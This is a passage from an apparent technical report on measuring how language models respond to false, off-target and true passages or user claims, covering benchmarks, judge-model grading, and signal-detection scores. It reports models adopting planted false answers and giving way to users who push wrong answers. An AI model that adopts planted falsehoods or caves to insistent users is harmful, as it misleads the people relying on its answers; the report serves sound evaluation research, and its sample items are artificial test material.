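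The length and fluency of a false passage also affect how likely a model is to follow it. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced a one-sentence false claim with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens (word pieces), all 31 models became more likely to give the false answer. The median increase was 19 points, and increases ranged from 1 to 57.

Another experiment added a paragraph about plant cells between the false claim and the question. When this paragraph was 128 tokens long, the share of answers that matched the false claim rose from 29% to 93% for Pythia-2.8B, an older open model. In some newer models, the share fell by as much as 39 percentage points. If the false passages in a test are longer than the true ones, some of the measured difference may come from the extra text.

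### Mistakes that people made

People make different mistakes from those a name-swapping program produces, so Huang and colleagues built RedditQA to test models on errors that people had written. They started with posts from Reddit, a discussion site, and used a program to discard those without substantial factual claims. GPT-4o then assessed whether the remaining claims might be inaccurate. For each suspect claim, it wrote a question with four options: the right answer, the wrong answer from the post, and two plausible alternatives. Another program checked that the post supported the wrong answer.

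Human annotators then reviewed each item. They checked that the question made sense on its own, that an authoritative source supported the right answer, and that the post led to the wrong one. They confirmed that the two alternatives were clearly incorrect and found evidence to serve as the true passage. They repaired flawed items where they could and discarded those they couldn't. The finished set has 226 questions, of which 176 are for testing.

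The table compares GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on RedditQA and on TriviaQA, whose passages GPT-4o had edited. The percentages cover all questions, not only known items, but the share of known items was about the same in both sets.

| Condition | RedditQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| No passage | 80.7% | 81.7% |
| False passage, told to use it | 12.5% | 12.3% |
| False passage, told it may be untrustworthy | 79.0% | 48.0% |

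When the prompt told the model to use the document, the posts misled it as badly as the edited text did. In the last row, Huang and colleagues also put the question first, which helps on its own. With both changes, the model ignored nearly all of the Reddit errors but only about half of the edited ones. Llama-3-8B showed a similar gap, with 47.1% on RedditQA and 23.3% on TriviaQA.

A likely reason is that forum posts are easy to recognise, so a warning gives the model a reason to distrust them, while GPT-4o's edited passages still read like reference material. It may also matter that RedditQA lists the right answer among the options and TriviaQA doesn't. Another possible reason is that GPT-4o chose which claims to include, so the set may lack errors that a language model finds hard to recognise.

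RedditQA's true passages come from authoritative sources or from the annotators and differ in style from the false ones, so a model could do well on both by trusting formal writing and distrusting casual writing. That habit is sensible on the internet but would not help against a false encyclopedia article. A researcher who wants to know whether a model checks claims against its memory should use edited pairs, then test separately on passages with human errors to see whether the results hold for natural text.

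### Memory strength and the style of the evidence

A model may remember one fact firmly and another barely, even if it gets both right. Li and colleagues measured this by grouping the answers to their seven paraphrases and calculating

S = Σ (Nᵢ/7) log(Nᵢ/7)

where Nᵢ is the number of answers in group i. If all seven answers agree, S is 0, the highest possible score. With natural logarithms, a split of six to one gives −0.41, and seven different answers give −1.95. The strongest of their four bands runs from −0.25 to 0, so a question belongs there only if all seven answers agree.

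Each model then received a short piece of evidence for a different answer and chose between its remembered answer, the new one, and "Uncertain". The six models, all from 2024 or earlier, included GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and several Llama models. All six chose the remembered answer more often as memory strength increased. Given one sentence of evidence, GPT-4 kept its remembered answer on 13% of PopQA questions, but on 50% of those from Natural Questions, which are generally about better-known subjects.

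Li and colleagues included questions on which the model's memory was wrong, so these figures are not false adoption rates. But they show that a single false adoption rate averages over very different cases. Two models with the same rate may differ in how strongly they remember the tested facts, so reporting the rate separately for strong and weak memories helps.

Asking a model for a fact directly is a safer way to check whether it knows the fact than relying on the fact's popularity, even though models probably saw famous facts more often in training. Fouilhé and colleagues found that 17 of their 31 models relied on memory more for frequently mentioned countries, but this relationship disappeared in Qwen3-32B, the largest model they tested. They also found that Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author of a single book in their test. Such a model can appear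 to follow false passages about authors over its own memory when it has no remembered answer.

How the evidence is written can matter as much as what the model remembers. The table shows GPT-4's choices on Natural Questions. The last row uses a slightly smaller set of questions, and the remaining replies were "Uncertain".

| Evidence | Kept the remembered answer | Adopted the new answer |
|---|---|---|
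| One sentence | 50.0% | 48.0% |
| The same sentence three times | 17.3% | 80.9% |
| The sentence and two paraphrases of it | 11.3% | 87.3% |
| Three sentences with added detail | 39.9% | 58.6% |

Repeating a sentence shifted GPT-4's answers much more than adding detail did, even though repetition adds no evidence, and paraphrases had the strongest effect. A model will therefore seem more resistant when each passage states the planted answer once than when each states it three times, though both figures are valid. The true and false passages should repeat their answers equally often, and the report should include an example.

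Claude 3.5's results show why abstentions need their own column. Given one sentence, it kept its remembered answer on 2.0% of the same questions, adopted the new one on 56.4%, and chose "Uncertain" on 41.6%. It looks far more easily swayed than GPT-4 if we compare how often each model kept its answer, but the two are much closer if we compare how often each adopted the new one.

### MisleadQA: false claims and true claims about something else

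MisleadQA, from October 2026, adds a kind of passage that paired tests usually leave out, which this report calls an off-target passage. It is true but does not answer the question. For the Nebraska question, which asks about 1997, it gives the minimum wage on January 1, 1998 as $5.15. The false passage supports the same wrong answer, so the researchers can compare the two directly.

Search systems often return off-target passages, which describe something other than what the question asks about. Wang and colleagues drew theirs from three sources: state minimum wages, questions whose answers depend on a date or place, and documents about different things with the same name. One item asks for the population of Adams Township in Clinton County, Ohio, but its off-target passage describes the Adams Township in Coshocton County.

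Off-target passages could not share more words with the question than the other passages did, because the extra overlap would have made them look more relevant. For questions about dates and places, the longest passage in a set could have at most 35% more words than the shortest. The right and planted answers were spread evenly over the first four positions. Two AI models and a human reviewer screened the 1,100 candidate items, and 959 entered the main set. In a later audit, annotators found a problem with one of 150 items.

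Six open-weight models of 8 to 32 billion parameters answered every question, with reasoning switched off and no instruction about how to use the passages. The table gives the average results on known items. The rows with the right passage also leave out the few items that a model got wrong when given that passage alone.

| Passages in the prompt | Right | Planted | Abstained | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
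| Off-target | 56.8% | 29.3% | 12.2% | 1.7% |
| False | 17.9% | 75.4% | 6.4% | 0.3% |
| Off-target and right | 98.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| False and right | 77.1% | 21.0% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

An off-target passage alone misled the models on an average of 29.3% of the questions they had answered correctly without help. OLMo-2-13B raised this average considerably with a rate of 72.8%, while the other five models averaged 20.6%. Adding the right passage almost eliminated these errors, which makes sense because a 1997 rate and a 1998 rate can both be true. The false passage contradicts the right one, so the models had to choose between them, and they gave the planted answer 21.0% of the time.

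The order of the passages had a large effect that this figure doesn't show. The models chose the planted answer 3.9% of the time when the right passage came first and 38.1% of the time when the false one did. For Qwen3-14B, the rates were 0.4% and 51.5%. Both passages came after the question and the options, so the first passage was also the closest to the question, and the experiment can't separate the effect of being first from the effect of being closest. A test that uses only one order could find almost no problem or a severe one, depending on which order it uses. In a search system that ranks its results, a false result at the top may do more harm than the same result further down.

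To check whether the models had noticed that a passage was about the wrong year or place, Wang and colleagues asked them in a separate request. The models recognised 62.4% of the off-target passages. On the known items where a model had recognised the mismatch, it still chose the planted answer 20.3% of the time, so models that can spot a mismatch when asked do not always use that ability while answering.

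The instruction described earlier told the models to use only passages that applied to the question and otherwise abstain. It also told them to abstain when passages conflicted and not to correct passages from outside knowledge. When the only passage was off-target, planted answers fell from 29.3% to 15.1%, but abstentions rose from 12.2% to 77.9% and right answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0%. Although the models were mostly following the instruction, users who wanted answers lost most of the correct ones the models had given before.

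With both the false and the right passage, planted answers fell from 21.0% to 12.6%, which again looked like a success, but right answers also fell, from 77.1% to 42.3%. With the right passage alone, accuracy over all 959 questions fell from 98.7% to 91.3%, and for Qwen3-8B to 77.9%. There was no false passage to resist and no reason to abstain, so the instruction only reduced accuracy. With the false passage alone, the instruction barely helped, because it told the models to follow any passage that applied to the question.

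The 75.4% also depends heavily on the kind of question: it was above 98% for minimum wages but 37.3% for questions that depend on a place. Few models can have reliably memorized Nebraska's 1997 minimum wage, so many of the wage items counted as known are probably lucky guesses. Larger models, or ones that reason before answering, might do better. The gap between false and off-target passages is more reliable, because it persisted on the items that stayed correct under all three option orders.

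### Grading the replies

Grading a multiple-choice answer only requires checking the letter. For free-form answers, graders usually search the reply for the right answer and the planted one, including other accepted names for each. For some of their datasets, Huang and colleagues count a reply as correct if the right answer appears anywhere in it. This works for most short answers, but it would also pass "Anne Archer, not Tami Lynn" when the right answer is Tami Lynn. Setiawan avoids this problem by having the model put its decision, answer and reasoning in separate fields, then checking only the answer.

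For longer replies, researchers often use another language model as a judge. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, from September 2026, shows how using a judge can produce a result by itself. The nine models had to turn short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences, and the researchers had swapped names, dates or places in some lists. One altered list dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013. Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the real date, which is an error in this task because the models had to reproduce the data as given.

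On a scale from 1 to 5, faithfulness scores fell by only 0.049 points on altered data when Kimi K3 was the judge, and by 0.177 points when DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview was. With only DeepSeek's scores, the researchers could have reported that models were clearly less faithful to data they disbelieved.

To find out which judge to trust, the researchers compared both with human scores, using a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On the 540 texts they had used to refine the judging instructions, Kimi reached 0.71 and DeepSeek 0.56. DeepSeek's result did not seem alarming at first, because 81% of its scores were within one point of the human ones. On 108 new texts, Kimi stayed at 0.71, while DeepSeek fell to 0.35.

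Even Kimi, the better judge, was biased toward texts from true data. It scored them 0.35 points higher than the humans did, but scored texts from altered data only 0.16 points higher. That difference of 0.19 is about four times the 0.049 effect Kimi had measured, so uneven leniency could account for the whole effect. The figures do not transfer exactly to the full set, because the human sample deliberately included many poor texts.

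A judge model will distort the comparison between true and false passages if it is more lenient when a reply matches the answer the judge would give itself. Equal leniency toward all replies leaves the comparison roughly intact. High overall agreement with humans can't rule out this distortion, so the tester needs human labels for replies to both true and false passages, and should calculate the judge's error rate separately for each. It also helps to give the judge both the right and the planted answer and ask which one the reply gives, so that it relies less on what it learned in training.

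The judge should not know which passages are false. When DeepSeek was told whether the data was true, altered or invented, its scores rose by 0.15 points on average, mostly for altered data, and its agreement with humans fell from 0.59 to 0.50. Kimi's scoring hardly changed. Running the same judge twice with identical instructions is also worthwhile, because 11% of DeepSeek's scores and 9% of Kimi's changed from one run to the next.

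## Scoring both abilities and separating judgment from willingness

After grading, the tester counts the results to get three rates. The correction rate, H, is measured on unknown items with true passages, and the false adoption rate, F, is measured on known items with false ones. The resistance rate, R, is the share of known items on which the model keeps its right answer despite a false passage. F and R add up to less than 100% if the model sometimes abstains or gives a third answer.

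Researchers publish these fractions under different names and divide by different totals, so two papers can report very different figures for the same behavior. Wu and colleagues report two biases, and Huang and colleagues report accuracy with true and with false passages. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) report adherence and deference rates in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*. The table shows how these measures correspond, where *a* is closed-book accuracy.

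| Published name | Used by | Items covered | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context bias | Wu and colleagues | Known, false passage | F |
| Prior bias | Wu and colleagues | Unknown, true passage | Share on which the model keeps its wrong answer, at most 1 − H |
| Accuracy given true contexts (Acc_t) | Huang and colleagues | All, true passage | About a + (1 − a)H |
| Accuracy given false contexts (Acc_f) | Huang and colleagues | All, false passage | About aR |
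| Situated faithfulness | Huang and colleagues | All, both passages | Mean of Acc_t and Acc_f |
| Correct source deference rate | Li, Chu and colleagues | Unknown, true assertion | H |
| Correct parametric adherence rate | Li, Chu and colleagues | Known, false assertion | R |
| Incorrect source deference rate | Li, Chu and colleagues | Known, false assertion | F |

### ClashEval's biases and their denominators

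ClashEval has more than 1,200 questions about drug doses, news, dates, sports records, names and places. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o write each question from a source page, then changed the answer in the text by varying amounts. They multiplied most numbers by ten factors between 0.1 and 10, and moved years by up to a century. They gave each name or place three false versions, from plausible to absurd. Bob Green, for example, could become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

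The six models date from 2024 and newer ones have long since replaced them, so their results are mainly useful as worked examples.

| Model | H | F | R | Neither answer, false passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.1% | 31.3% | 58.5% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 88.1% | 40.1% | 43.6% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86.0% | 49.0% | 38.8% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 60.8% | 32.7% | 6.5% |
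| GPT-3.5 | 84.1% | 62.6% | 23.7% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3 | 79.3% | 52.9% | 20.8% | 26.3% |

The paper's formal definition of context bias counts any wrong answer to a known item with a false passage, but column F counts only the planted answer. By column F, Llama-3 does better than GPT-4o. If we count every wrong answer, GPT-4o does better, with a context bias of 67.3% compared with 79.2% for Llama-3.

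In the text of the paper, Claude Opus has a context bias of 15.7% and a prior bias of 2.1%. In the detailed results, the rates are about twice as high, at 31.3% and 4.2%, and the other five models show the same discrepancy. Wu and colleagues seem to have calculated the lower rates by pooling equal numbers of both cases and dividing each error count by the whole pool, although each error can occur in only half of it. Claude Opus's published accuracy suggests this, because at 74.3% it is exactly the mean of the model's H and R.

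Both denominators are valid, but a reader who compared the 15.7% with a rate of 31.3% from another paper would think one model was twice as resistant as the other, even though they behaved identically. A tester can prevent this mistake by reporting the number of items behind each percentage.

ClashEval's accuracy is therefore (H + R)/2, so a model scores 50% whether it copies every passage (H = 1, R = 0) or ignores every passage (H = 0, R = 1). Llama-3 scored 50.0% and GPT-3.5 scored 53.9%.

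### Averages that reward ignoring the passage

Huang and colleagues average over all questions without first sorting them into known and unknown items. With a true passage, a model should get its known items right and will also get a share H of the unknown ones. With a false passage, it gets only a share R of its known items right. Leaving lucky guesses aside, situated faithfulness is therefore

SF = ½[a + (1 − a)H + aR]

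The highest possible value is (1 + a)/2. The table shows the mean and two alternatives to it for models with a closed-book accuracy of 80%. The third row uses Claude Opus's H and R from ClashEval.

| Model | Acc_t | Acc_f | Mean (SF) | Harmonic mean | Passed in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores every passage | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Copies every passage | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
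| Has Claude Opus's H and R | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Makes no avoidable mistake | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

A model that never uses a passage scores 0.80 out of a possible 0.90, well above one that accepts nine in ten corrections and resists more than half of the false passages. Always ignoring the passage scores a, the share of questions the model can answer from memory, and always copying it scores 0.50, so which strategy scores higher depends only on whether a is above 0.50.

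The same thing happens with real models. Averaged over six datasets, GPT-4o scored 53.9% on situated faithfulness when Huang and colleagues gave it passages in the usual way, but its closed-book accuracy was 70.8%. Deleting the passages would have raised its score by 17 points. Llama-3-8B had a lower closed-book accuracy, 47.4%, and scored 51.0% with passages. Huang and colleagues caution that closed-book accuracy does not measure situated faithfulness, but a model should still score higher with passages than without them.

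The formula also weights the two abilities unequally. At a closed-book accuracy of 80%, a ten-point gain in resistance raises the mean by four points, while the same gain in correction raises it by one.

The harmonic mean, 2xy/(x + y), stays close to the lower of two numbers. The harmonic mean of Acc_t and Acc_f is zero for the copying model but still 0.80 for the ignoring model. The harmonic mean of H and R is better because it is zero for both. But a model that chooses between its memory and the passage at random, with equal probability, has H = R = 0.5, so it scores 0.5 without judging which is correct.

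The last column gives the share of questions the model gets right with both the true and the false passage. The two accuracies, x and y, don't determine this share. It is at least x + y − 1, which it equals when the model never fails both versions of a question, and at most the smaller of x and y.

*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* uses this kind of score for 39 models, though its pairs contrast a passage that contains the answer with one that lacks it. A model passes a pair if it answers correctly with the first and abstains with the second. Averaged over four sets of questions, Gemma 4 31B answered correctly with 76.5% of the passages that contained the answer and abstained with 77.0% of those that lacked it. Given those rates, it could have passed between 53.5% and 76.5% of pairs, and it passed 57.6%. It failed both halves of only about 4% of pairs, so it mostly made the two kinds of mistake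 on different questions.

Pairwise scoring works well there because always answering and always abstaining both score zero. It works badly for true and false passages because a model can pass the false version only if it already knows the answer. Items the model doesn't know can therefore never count, and a model that ignores every passage gets the highest possible score. Anyone who uses pairwise scoring for such passages should restrict it to known items and report H separately.

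### Deriving d′ and c

H and F, even when reported together, do not show why a model adopts many false passages. It may be unable to tell them from true ones, or it may be able to tell them apart but accept anything that is not plainly absurd. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates these explanations.

Suppose a model in effect scores each passage for believability and adopts the passage's answer if the score is above a threshold λ. Across items, the scores for false passages follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores for true passages follow the same distribution, but with a mean of d′. The better the model tells true passages from false ones, the larger d′ is.

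Let Φ(x) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and let z be its inverse, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. Then

F = Φ(−λ), so z(F) = −λ

H = Φ(d′ − λ), so z(H) = d′ − λ

Subtracting the first from the second removes the threshold:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The criterion c is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two means, which is at d′/2:

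c = λ − d′/2 = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A negative c means that the model adopts passages readily, and a positive c that it is reluctant.

For Claude Opus, H is 0.901 and F is 0.313, so z(H) is 1.29 and z(F) is −0.49. That gives a d′ of about 1.77 and a c of −0.40. For GPT-4o, H is 0.903 and F is 0.608, so z(H) is 1.30 and z(F) is 0.27. That gives a d′ of 1.02 and a c of −0.79.

| Model in ClashEval | d′ | c |
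|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 1.77 | −0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.43 | −0.46 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.11 | −0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 1.02 | −0.79 |
| Llama-3 | 0.74 | −0.44 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.68 | −0.66 |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o have almost the same correction rate, so a test with only true passages could not have distinguished them. Only part of the gap in their false adoption rates comes from GPT-4o's greater willingness to adopt. If each model kept its d′ but had a c of zero, Claude Opus would have an H of 81% and an F of 19%, and GPT-4o would have an H of 70% and an F of 30%.

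Another ClashEval experiment shows why d′ and c are worth calculating. Wu and colleagues added four more documents to each prompt, chosen for their similarity to the question, and found that both models followed false passages less often. The paper reports only the rates, but we can calculate d′ and c from them.

| Model and documents | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one | 90.3% | 58.2% | 1.09 | −0.75 |
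| GPT-4o, five | 86.8% | 38.3% | 1.41 | −0.41 |
| Claude Opus, one | 90.1% | 28.7% | 1.85 | −0.36 |
| Claude Opus, five | 77.8% | 23.7% | 1.48 | −0.02 |

False adoption fell for both models, but GPT-4o got better at separating true from false while Claude Opus got worse. Claude Opus's correction fell by 12 points and its false adoption by 5, mainly because it adopted fewer answers of any kind.

A comparison with chance can also help separate judgment from willingness when a method overrides some of the model's answers. Wu and colleagues took GPT-4o's closed-book answer and its answer with the passage, ranked each by probability among other answers of the same type, and kept whichever ranked higher. Accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but prior bias also rose, from 2.1% to 8.5% of the pool, as one would expect if the model fell back on its memory more often. So they also replaced randomly chosen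 answers with closed-book ones until prior bias reached 8.5%. Accuracy was then only 57.5%, so the ranking must have carried information about which source to trust.

### Twenty-seven models and four types of behavior

In April 2026, Li, Chu and colleagues published a much larger comparison, covering 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. They used multiple-choice questions about common sense and school mathematics. Each question came in 13 versions: one with no outside claim, four with a right or wrong claim from either a user or a document, and eight with one claim from the user and one from the document.

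The "documents" are single sentences, such as "The answer is bank, documents say." In a second version, the sentence repeats some of the question's wording and ends with a phrase like "according to recent findings". This keeps the user's claim and the document's claim almost identical except for the attribution, but it tests how models respond to a mention of a document more than how they read one. Half of the single-claim results concern users' claims rather than passages.

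Li, Chu and colleagues sort models by whether H and R reach 50%. A model is "selective" if both do, "impressionable" if only H does, "rigid" if only R does, and "unreliable" if neither does. Depending on the dataset and the source of the claim, 18 to 26 of the 27 models were impressionable. Mean H ranged from 78% to 90%, and mean R from only 31% to 41%.

Models generally gave more weight to documents than to users. They accepted slightly more corrections from documents but were also less resistant to false claims in them, as would be expected if they were more willing to adopt what documents say. When both sources were present, models relied more on whichever claim was closer to the question.

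In the Llama and Qwen families, training after the initial text-prediction stage raised average resistance on the mathematics questions from 0.16 to 0.42, while H fell from 0.83 to 0.77. On the common-sense questions, resistance rose only from 0.34 to 0.35. Resistance may have improved on the mathematics questions because models can check arithmetic by redoing it.

The four types are easy to understand, but the 50% cutoffs make them a poor measure of judgment. The coin-tossing model from earlier would count as selective despite a d′ of zero. ClashEval's Claude Sonnet, with an H of 88.1% and an R of 43.6%, would count as impressionable despite a d′ of 1.43.

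This matters for the paper's fine-tuning result. Li, Chu and colleagues trained two models in two ways, on plain questions and on a mixture of all 13 versions, always with the right answer as the target. The table gives the models' H and R, averaged over both datasets and both sources. The paper does not list F beside them, so d′ and c are calculated here with F = 1 − R. If the models sometimes gave a third answer, F would be lower than this and the true d′ somewhat higher.

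| Model and training | H | R | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.49 | −1.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, plain questions | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.68 | −0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B, mixture | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3-8B, before | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.41 | −0.88 |
| Llama-3-8B, plain questions | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.50 | −0.56 |
| Llama-3-8B, mixture | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.61 | −0.08 |

The mixture moved both models from impressionable to selective, which the paper presents as a significant gain in discrimination. The gain seems modest. The larger change is in c, as both models went from adopting nearly everything to being about neutral. Qwen3-8B's acceptance of corrections fell from 92% to 65%, a loss the paper plays down by describing willingness to accept corrections as still high.

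Training also raised Qwen3-8B's closed-book accuracy from 66.1% to 74.6%, which changed the sets of known and unknown items. The rates before and after training therefore cover different sets of questions, and the items that remained unknown were probably harder.

### A study of claims made by users

*Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, October 2026) directly reports d′ and c, with confidence intervals, for seven models, including recent ones. It studies conversations in which users dispute a model's answer, rather than passages given to the model, but its method can also be applied to passages.

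They screened about 1,860 questions per model in law, health, business, computing, science and mathematics. Each model answered every question four times, three of them with some randomness, and they kept only the questions where all four answers agreed. From these, they took up to 150 that the model got right and up to 150 that it got wrong. A scripted user then pushed for a wrong answer to the first group and the right answer to the second, using the same wording for both.

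The user simply disagreed, claimed expertise, repeated the answer up to five times, or cited a textbook. The textbook was real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong. The user never gave reasoning, so the model could only re-examine the question or go by how the user sounded. In some conversations, used as a control, the user only asked the model to double-check.

| Model and challenge | F | H | d′ | c |
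|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro, plain disagreement | 2.8% | 39.5% | 1.63 | 1.08 |
| GPT-6 Luna Pro, textbook | 14.0% | 69.7% | 1.58 | 0.28 |
| GPT-6 Luna Pro, repetition | 21.3% | 82.8% | 1.72 | −0.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, plain disagreement | 55.3% | 79.1% | 0.68 | −0.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, textbook | 97.3% | 92.7% | −0.45 | −1.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, repetition | 92.7% | 95.7% | 0.25 | −1.55 |

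The results for GPT-6 Luna Pro show a shift almost entirely in willingness. Compared with plain disagreement, repetition made it give way almost eight times as often to users who were wrong and twice as often to users who were right, but d′ hardly changed. The two GPT-6 models had a d′ between 1.5 and 1.8 under every kind of pressure, while DeepSeek and the three Ministral models stayed below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B gave way in at least 96% of conversations, whether or not the user was right.

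Compared with plain disagreement, citing a textbook lowered c in five of the seven models. It also lowered d′ in DeepSeek and the Ministral models. The drop in d′ is surprising because only users who were right cited real books, so a model that recognised the titles had an extra clue. DeepSeek gave way slightly more often to an invented book than to a real one, though the interval for the resulting d′ just includes zero.

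Basta and colleagues also tried instructing the model to re-check its answer when a user insisted or claimed expertise, but to change it only for an argument or fact that survived the check. With GPT-6 Luna and a user who claimed expertise, F fell from 6.7% to 0.7%. A study that measured only resistance would have reported a 90% reduction in errors. But H also fell, from 60.8% to 31.9%, so the model rejected most valid corrections. Its c rose by 0.82, while d′ did not reliably improve.

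Under the instruction, Llama 3.3 70B gave way to wrong experts 10.7% of the time, down from 97.3%, and to right ones 38.0% of the time, down from 98.6%. Of the three models tested, only Llama's discrimination improved. Part of that gain is an artefact, because its original rates were too close to 100% to give a reliable d′. Ministral 3B, the third model, gave way about as often as before.

### What can distort d′

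A model can have a high d′ without judging whether the passage is correct. H comes from questions the model gets wrong and F from questions it gets right, and a model is usually less sure of its answers to the first group. Suppose a model never assesses the passage, but adopts the passage's answer 90% of the time when unsure of its own and 30% of the time when sure. If it is unsure on every question it gets wrong and sure on every question it gets right, its d′ is about 1.8, as high as Claude Opus's.

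The control conversations in the user study show the effect. When the user only asked DeepSeek to double-check and proposed no answer, it changed 12.4% of its wrong answers and none of its right ones. That gives a d′ of 1.57, higher than under any of the challenges, even though there was no claim to judge. In ClashEval, too, models adopted the passage's answer less often when they had assigned a high probability to their own. But they also adopted it less often when it was further from the correct answer, so the passage's content also affected their choices.

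Relying on self-doubt is a sensible policy for a model with good self-knowledge, but it fails when the model is sure of something false, or when it is unsure and the passage is false. The runs with false passages on questions the model can't answer test for this reliance. If the model adopts the false answers as often as it adopts right answers from true passages on the same questions, its d′ reflects doubt about itself rather than an assessment of the passage.

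The formulas also assume that scores vary equally for true and false passages. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested the corresponding assumption for three small models' confidence in their own answers, a different task from judging passages. Under equal variance, a plot of z(H) against z(F) at different thresholds is a straight line with a slope of 1. The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions, mostly between about 0.5 and 0.8.

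If the slope is s and not 1, moving the threshold changes d′ even though the model's judgment stays the same. Take a slope of 0.6 and a model that has an F of 50% and an H of 88.5%, for a d′ of 1.20. Told to be more careful, it drops to an F of 5% and an H of 58.4%, and its d′ rises to 1.86. The measure

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(F)]

corrects for this, and is about 1.46 in both cases. Estimating s takes several operating points from the same model, so a single pair of rates can't reveal the problem. Basta and colleagues did not test the assumption either.

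F leaves out abstentions and third answers, so it can understate how often false passages make a model lose its right answer. Llama-3's F looked moderate because the model gave neither its own answer nor the planted one on 26.3% of ClashEval's known items with false passages. If F included every known item on which the model lost its right answer, Llama-3's d′ would fall from 0.74 to zero, and GPT-4o's only from 1.02 to 0.85. F should still count only planted answers, because abstaining is often better than repeating a falsehood, but reports should give the full breakdown of replies beside d′.

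Rates of exactly 0 or 100% make z infinite. Basta and colleagues use the usual correction, adding half a reply to the count and one to the total, so 150 out of 150 becomes 150.5 out of 151. The d′ then depends heavily on one or two replies, so they treat Llama 3.3's values as uninterpretable.

Even with less extreme rates, d′ is imprecise in small tests. With n₁ unknown and n₀ known items, and φ as the height of the normal curve, its standard error is approximately

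√[H(1 − H)/(n₁φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F)/(n₀φ(z(F))²)]

For GPT-6 Luna Pro and the textbook, with about 150 items of each kind, this gives a 95% margin of about ±0.33. Basta and colleagues got nearly the same interval, 1.28 to 1.94, by randomly resampling the questions 2,000 times and keeping all conversations about a question together. The same grouping is necessary in a test like ClashEval, because ten altered versions of one page are not ten independent questions. GPT-6 Luna's d′ of 1.50 lies well inside Luna Pro's interval, so the study can't show which of the two judges better. With 1,000 items of each kind, the margin would shrink to about ±0.13.

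## How the mix of true and false passages changes the conclusion

If a model answers 80% of questions correctly from memory, it scores 80% on a test with equal numbers of true and false passages by ignoring every passage, and 50% by copying every one. The tester would therefore advise against using passages. But if only one passage in twenty is false in actual use, copying gives 95%, and the advice is wrong.

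Let q be the share of passages that are false. With Acc_t and Acc_f as the accuracies given true and false passages, overall accuracy is

A(q) = (1 − q)·Acc_t + q·Acc_f

If a fraction q of the passages is false, a model that always copies the passage scores 1 − q, and one that always ignores it scores 0.8, so copying is better whenever q is below 20%. A plain average of Acc_t and Acc_f, such as situated faithfulness, weights them as if q were 50%.

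### The break-even share

Suppose method X is g points more accurate than method Y with true passages and l points less accurate with false ones. X's overall lead is (1 − q)g − ql, which is zero at

q* = g/(g + l)

X is better below the break-even point q*, and Y is better above it. If one method is better with both true and false passages, there is no break-even point and the mix doesn't affect the choice.

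In the earlier example, a model with Claude Opus's rates that answers 80% of questions from memory had an Acc_t of 98% and an Acc_f of 47%. Copying every passage scores 2 points higher than this model when the passages are true and 47 points lower when they are false, so copying is better only when q is below 4%. Ignoring every passage is the best of the three strategies when q is above 35%. Between those values, the model's own judgment gives the highest accuracy.

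The same formula shows when retrieval is worth using. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) asked six models health questions, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. They used web documents that human assessors had judged helpful or harmful. The table gives accuracy on 27 general health questions and the break-even calculated from it.

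| Model | No document | Helpful document | Harmful document | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 98.2% | 37.7% | 15% |
| Llama-3 8B | 81.6% | 93.9% | 38.3% | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 98.7% | 43.4% | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4% | 97.4% | 36.0% | 44% |
| Phi-4 | 66.7% | 96.5% | 34.8% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.0% | 92.6% | 33.7% | 50% |

Models that answer more questions correctly without a document have less to gain from one, so a smaller share of false documents is generally enough to cancel the benefit. These break-even shares are rough because 27 questions give a very imprecise estimate of closed-book accuracy. For GPT-4.1, the 95% interval for that accuracy is 74% to 100%, which would put its break-even share anywhere from 0 to 40%.

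The break-even also depends on how persuasive the false documents are. When a language model wrote them from scratch to argue for the wrong answer, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell to 4.4% and its break-even fell to 10%. On separate questions about COVID-19, harmful documents misled GPT-4.1 much less often, and its break-even was 36%.

### When a wrong answer costs more than no answer

Accuracy treats an abstention as no better than a wrong answer, which is unreasonable for something like a drug dose. Score a right answer +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, where L is the cost of an error. If C is the share of right answers and W the share of wrong ones, the average score is

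S(q) = (1 − q)(C_t − L·W_t) + q(C_f − L·W_f)

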